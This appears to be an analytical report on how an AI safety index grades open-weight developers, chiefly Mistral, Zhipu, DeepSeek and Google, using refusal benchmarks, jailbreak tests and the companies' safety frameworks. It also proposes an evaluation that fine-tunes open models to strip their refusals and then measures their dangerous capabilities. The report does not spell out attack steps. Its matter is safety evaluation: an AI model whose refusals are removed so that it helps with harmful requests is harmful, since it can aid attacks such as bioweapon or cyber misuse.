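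Google's entry is much fuller. It lists giving Gemini more computing time for each answer, connecting it to software tools and questioning it over several turns. It doesn't list a "helpful-only" model, a version that follows instructions but hasn't been trained to refuse. The entries for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI all list either such a model or one that refuses less often.

A helpful-only model is a closed developer's closest equivalent to an open model with its refusals removed. The gap in Google's entry matters for Gemma because Google's tests of Gemini are evidence of Gemma's safety only if refusals didn't lower Gemini's scores.

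The entry doesn't prove that Google never tests such a version, and the institute's summary of the domain credits the leading companies as a group with testing helpful-only models. But Google reported giving outside evaluators less access than OpenAI and Meta did. The most it reported giving them was a model with its safety filters switched off but its trained refusals intact, while OpenAI and Meta reported providing a helpful-only or base model.

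### What the safety benchmarks show

Reviewers of Current Harms had four sets of benchmark results. HELM Safety and AIR-Bench come from Stanford University. HELM Safety combines five tests of harmful answers, bias and excessive caution. AIR-Bench has 5,694 prompts that a model should refuse, in 314 categories drawn from regulations and company policies. TrustLLM covers truthfulness, privacy and fairness as well as safety. The Center for AI Safety's set includes tests of lying under pressure and attacks on AI agents. Lower scores are better on this set.

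| Model | HELM Safety | HELM Safety without its bias test | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Center for AI Safety (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

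Mistral Large 3 comes last on all four, but its HELM Safety average of 0.67 is a poor measure of its safeguards. The average includes a score of 0.14 on BBQ, a test of social bias. BBQ questions have three options, so random guessing would score about 0.33. HELM marks the test by exact match, so a score this low suggests the model often answered in the wrong format.

Gemini scored 0.00 on the same test, BBQ, but its average is listed as 0.87. Its five scores average 0.70, so the listed figure seems to exclude BBQ, unlike Mistral's. The third column, which is not the institute's own calculation, excludes BBQ for every model, which puts Mistral slightly above GLM-5.1.

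GLM-5.1 does badly in that column because it scored only 0.46 on XSTest, which checks whether a model can be both harmless and helpful. That may be because it refuses too many innocent questions. On HarmBench, which tests resistance to jailbreaks and harmful requests, GLM-5.1 scored 0.80 and Mistral 0.47.

AIR-Bench is stronger evidence against Mistral. It is a large test made up only of requests a model should refuse. Mistral refused 40% of them, while Zhipu's GLM-5.1 refused 94%. Mistral's lowest score was 21%, on system and operational risks, the category that includes cybersecurity. These results also contain errors, since Gemini's average of 0.77 is lower than its score in each of the four main categories, but no plausible error would close the gap between Mistral and Zhipu.

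These figures are for Large 3. Mistral's own tests suggest that Large 4 is better than Large 3 at refusing cyber requests, but they used different prompts, so the results aren't directly comparable.

All these benchmarks test models as their developers release them, so the scores are useful to people who run an open model unchanged but are very little help in judging a fine-tuned version.

A virology test from the Center for AI Safety suggests that some models have few refusals for downstream modification to remove. The test uses expert questions that a model should refuse because the answers could help someone make a dangerous virus. The Future of Life Institute describes it as measuring refusals but marks lower scores as better, so the scores are presumably the percentage of questions that a model answered. GLM-5.1 scored 98.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.6 Max 99.5, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and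 Mistral Large 3 both 100, compared with 42.3 for Claude Opus 4.7.

If that is right, these five developers' models answered almost everything in the test, and removing their refusals would change very little. The danger would depend on whether their answers were correct and detailed enough to help, which the test doesn't measure. A stronger model that answers every question is more dangerous than a weaker one that does the same, but both get the same score.

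### Whether the index penalises open release

Mistral could object, with some basis, that the index penalises open release. No tamper-resistant safeguard has reliably withstood attacks by outsiders, so a company that publishes its best model currently cannot get a good entry on fine-tuning. The surest way to improve the entry would be to keep the weights private, but customers often choose Mistral because it publishes them.

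Zhipu's grade is strong evidence that the objection doesn't explain Mistral's results. Zhipu also publishes the weights of its frontier model and has the same fine-tuning entry as Mistral, but it got a C- in Current Harms while Mistral got an F, a difference of at least one point on the 4.3-point scale. Identical entries can't explain that difference, however much weight the reviewers gave to fine-tuning, unless they treated the two companies differently.

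Alibaba also got a C- in the domain, although its rated model is closed. Keeping weights private does not guarantee a good grade, since xAI also keeps its frontier weights private and got an F.

Open release can't explain Mistral's last place overall either. With all indicators in the domain counted equally, an A+ for fine-tuning would raise Mistral's overall score by about 0.08, from 0.33 to 0.41. DeepSeek, the next lowest, has 0.47. To close that gap, Mistral would need 0.14 more overall, or 0.84 more in Current Harms. Even if Mistral's current mark for fine-tuning were zero, the indicator would need a weight of

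0.84 / 4.3 ≈ 20%

within the domain, nearly twice an equal share. DeepSeek would also have to gain nothing from the change, even though it publishes its weights as well.

DeepSeek has a better case than Mistral. DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro have almost the same scores on AIR-Bench and TrustLLM, and DeepSeek does better on HELM Safety when BBQ is left out. Yet Google got a C in Current Harms and DeepSeek got a D-. Open release may be part of the reason, but reviewers also praised Google's watermarking and had evidence that a DeepSeek database had exposed more than a million records, including users' chats.

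The scores across all nine companies are consistent with a modest penalty for publishing weights. With each letter grade counted at its lowest value, the three companies that publish their frontier weights average about 0.8 in Current Harms, while the six that don't average about 1.5. This is weak evidence because there are so few companies and because the closed group includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which spend far more on safety than Mistral can.

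The index also gives open release some credit through its privacy indicator, in the same domain, which favours companies that let people download a model's weights and run it privately. A reviewer who weighted the two indicators equally might find that the effects of open release roughly cancelled out.

Mistral could raise its grades without closing its models. It has an F in four domains besides Current Harms, and in two of them the main problem is that it has published neither a safety framework nor tests for dangerous capabilities. It also didn't answer the institute's survey, which would have let it describe unpublished work. The institute's recommendations to Mistral, which don't include withholding the weights, are to publish a full framework, engage seriously with existential risks and improve its benchmark results.

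Mistral can fairly object that it may be in the index largely because it is European. The institute selects companies mainly for the capability of their models but also includes at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral's last place among nine of the most prominent developers doesn't show that it is less careful than the many smaller companies the institute never graded.

A more serious weakness of the fine-tuning indicator is that it doesn't distinguish careful open developers from careless ones. The Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 entry for gpt-oss doesn't mention OpenAI's adversarial fine-tuning test and gives the model the same label as Gemma and DeepSeek's R1. The indicator covers one kind of safeguard from the fifth level of the five-level scale but omits the fourth level, assessment of the modified model. It also has no obvious place for a rule on when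 to withhold weights. Mistral could do everything currently possible to prepare for modification and still get the entry it has now.

### Ratings of frameworks and transparency

Such preparation could in principle raise a developer's score in the Safety Frameworks domain. The domain's four indicators follow a structure developed by SaferAI, the nonprofit that compared GLM-5.2 with leading closed models. SaferAI shared the evidence behind its own ratings with the Future of Life Institute, whose reviewers then assigned the grades.

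Under this structure, a company should identify risks in several ways, including by attacking its own models and analysing how harm could occur. It should set measurable limits and link each one to a response. It should control access to its models, prevent misuse and provide evidence that its measures work. It should also make clear who is responsible for each risk and who can independently check the decisions.

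None of the four definitions mentions open release or modification by other people, but the second could easily cover both. SaferAI pairs a key risk indicator, which shows how dangerous a model is becoming, with a key control indicator, which shows whether the safeguards are good enough. An open developer could use its own fine-tuned model's score on a biology test as the risk indicator and commit to withholding the weights if the score passed a stated limit. This would be a fifth-level release condition, and an outside rater could check it.

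The third indicator is harder for an open developer to satisfy because it includes containment, which means controlling who has access to a model. A company gives up that control when it publishes the weights. Reviewers praised Google for basing its security levels on RAND's scale, but these levels do not affect what people do with Gemma.

A framework can treat open release as a separate case. According to the institute, Meta's framework has staff record the planned type of deployment, with open release as one option, when they predict a new model's capabilities and which mitigations would suit it. The people assessing the model therefore know early whether outsiders will be able to change it, though this step doesn't commit Meta to testing a modified version.

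Reviewers still had to grade the four developers that had no frameworks. Zhipu and Alibaba got a D-, partly because they have dedicated safety teams, while DeepSeek and Mistral got an F. All four received some credit for signing general safety commitments, which one reviewer called "generic". The difference between a D- and an F therefore does not reflect how the companies handle modification.

SaferAI also publishes a ranking of companies' public frameworks, last updated in July 2026, according to the institute. Of the six developers, only Google and NVIDIA have a framework on METR's list for SaferAI to assess. A good score would be evidence of sound written rules, but it wouldn't show whether the company followed them or whether they covered its open models. For example, the one promise on fine-tuning in NVIDIA's framework applies only to frontier models in the company's own software.

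Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index instead scores how much companies disclose, which is separate from safety. A developer could fully describe its data, compute and training methods and still publish a model whose refusals anyone can remove in an hour.

### Testing a modified model

An outside rater could test the effects of modification directly by measuring how often an open model refuses harmful requests and how well it performs dangerous tasks, fine-tuning it with a fixed set of examples and a fixed budget, and then repeating both measurements. CAISI has already taken the initial measurements for GLM-5.2. Fine-tuning attacks on small models are cheap, but retraining a model as large as GLM-5 would cost considerably more.

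The rater would need to report the refusal rate and the capability score together. Suppose fine-tuning reduced the refusal rate on AIR-Bench to 5% for both GLM-5.1 and Mistral Large 3. GLM-5.1's rate would have dropped by 89 percentage points and Mistral's by 35. A rating based on the drop alone would favour Mistral, even though the two modified models would be equally likely to help with an attack and the more capable one would be more dangerous. Zhipu's better refusals would still protect ordinary users of the original model but wouldn't make the modified version safer.

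A second test could measure how much safety a model loses by accident when it is fine-tuned on harmless data, such as customer-service conversations. A rater could fine-tune Gemma, Nemotron, Qwen and Mistral's models on the same data and compare how reliably they still refuse harmful requests.

Raters have some reason to be cautious, because detailed instructions for removing refusals could help attackers. Raters could publish the scores and keep the training data and modified weights private. The added risk would be small in any case, since many modified models are already in circulation. The developers' current licences also allow this kind of testing.

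The rater would also have to grade the models that people can download, not each company's flagship. Google would then have a separate result for Gemma, Alibaba for its open Qwen models, and NVIDIA for Nemotron.
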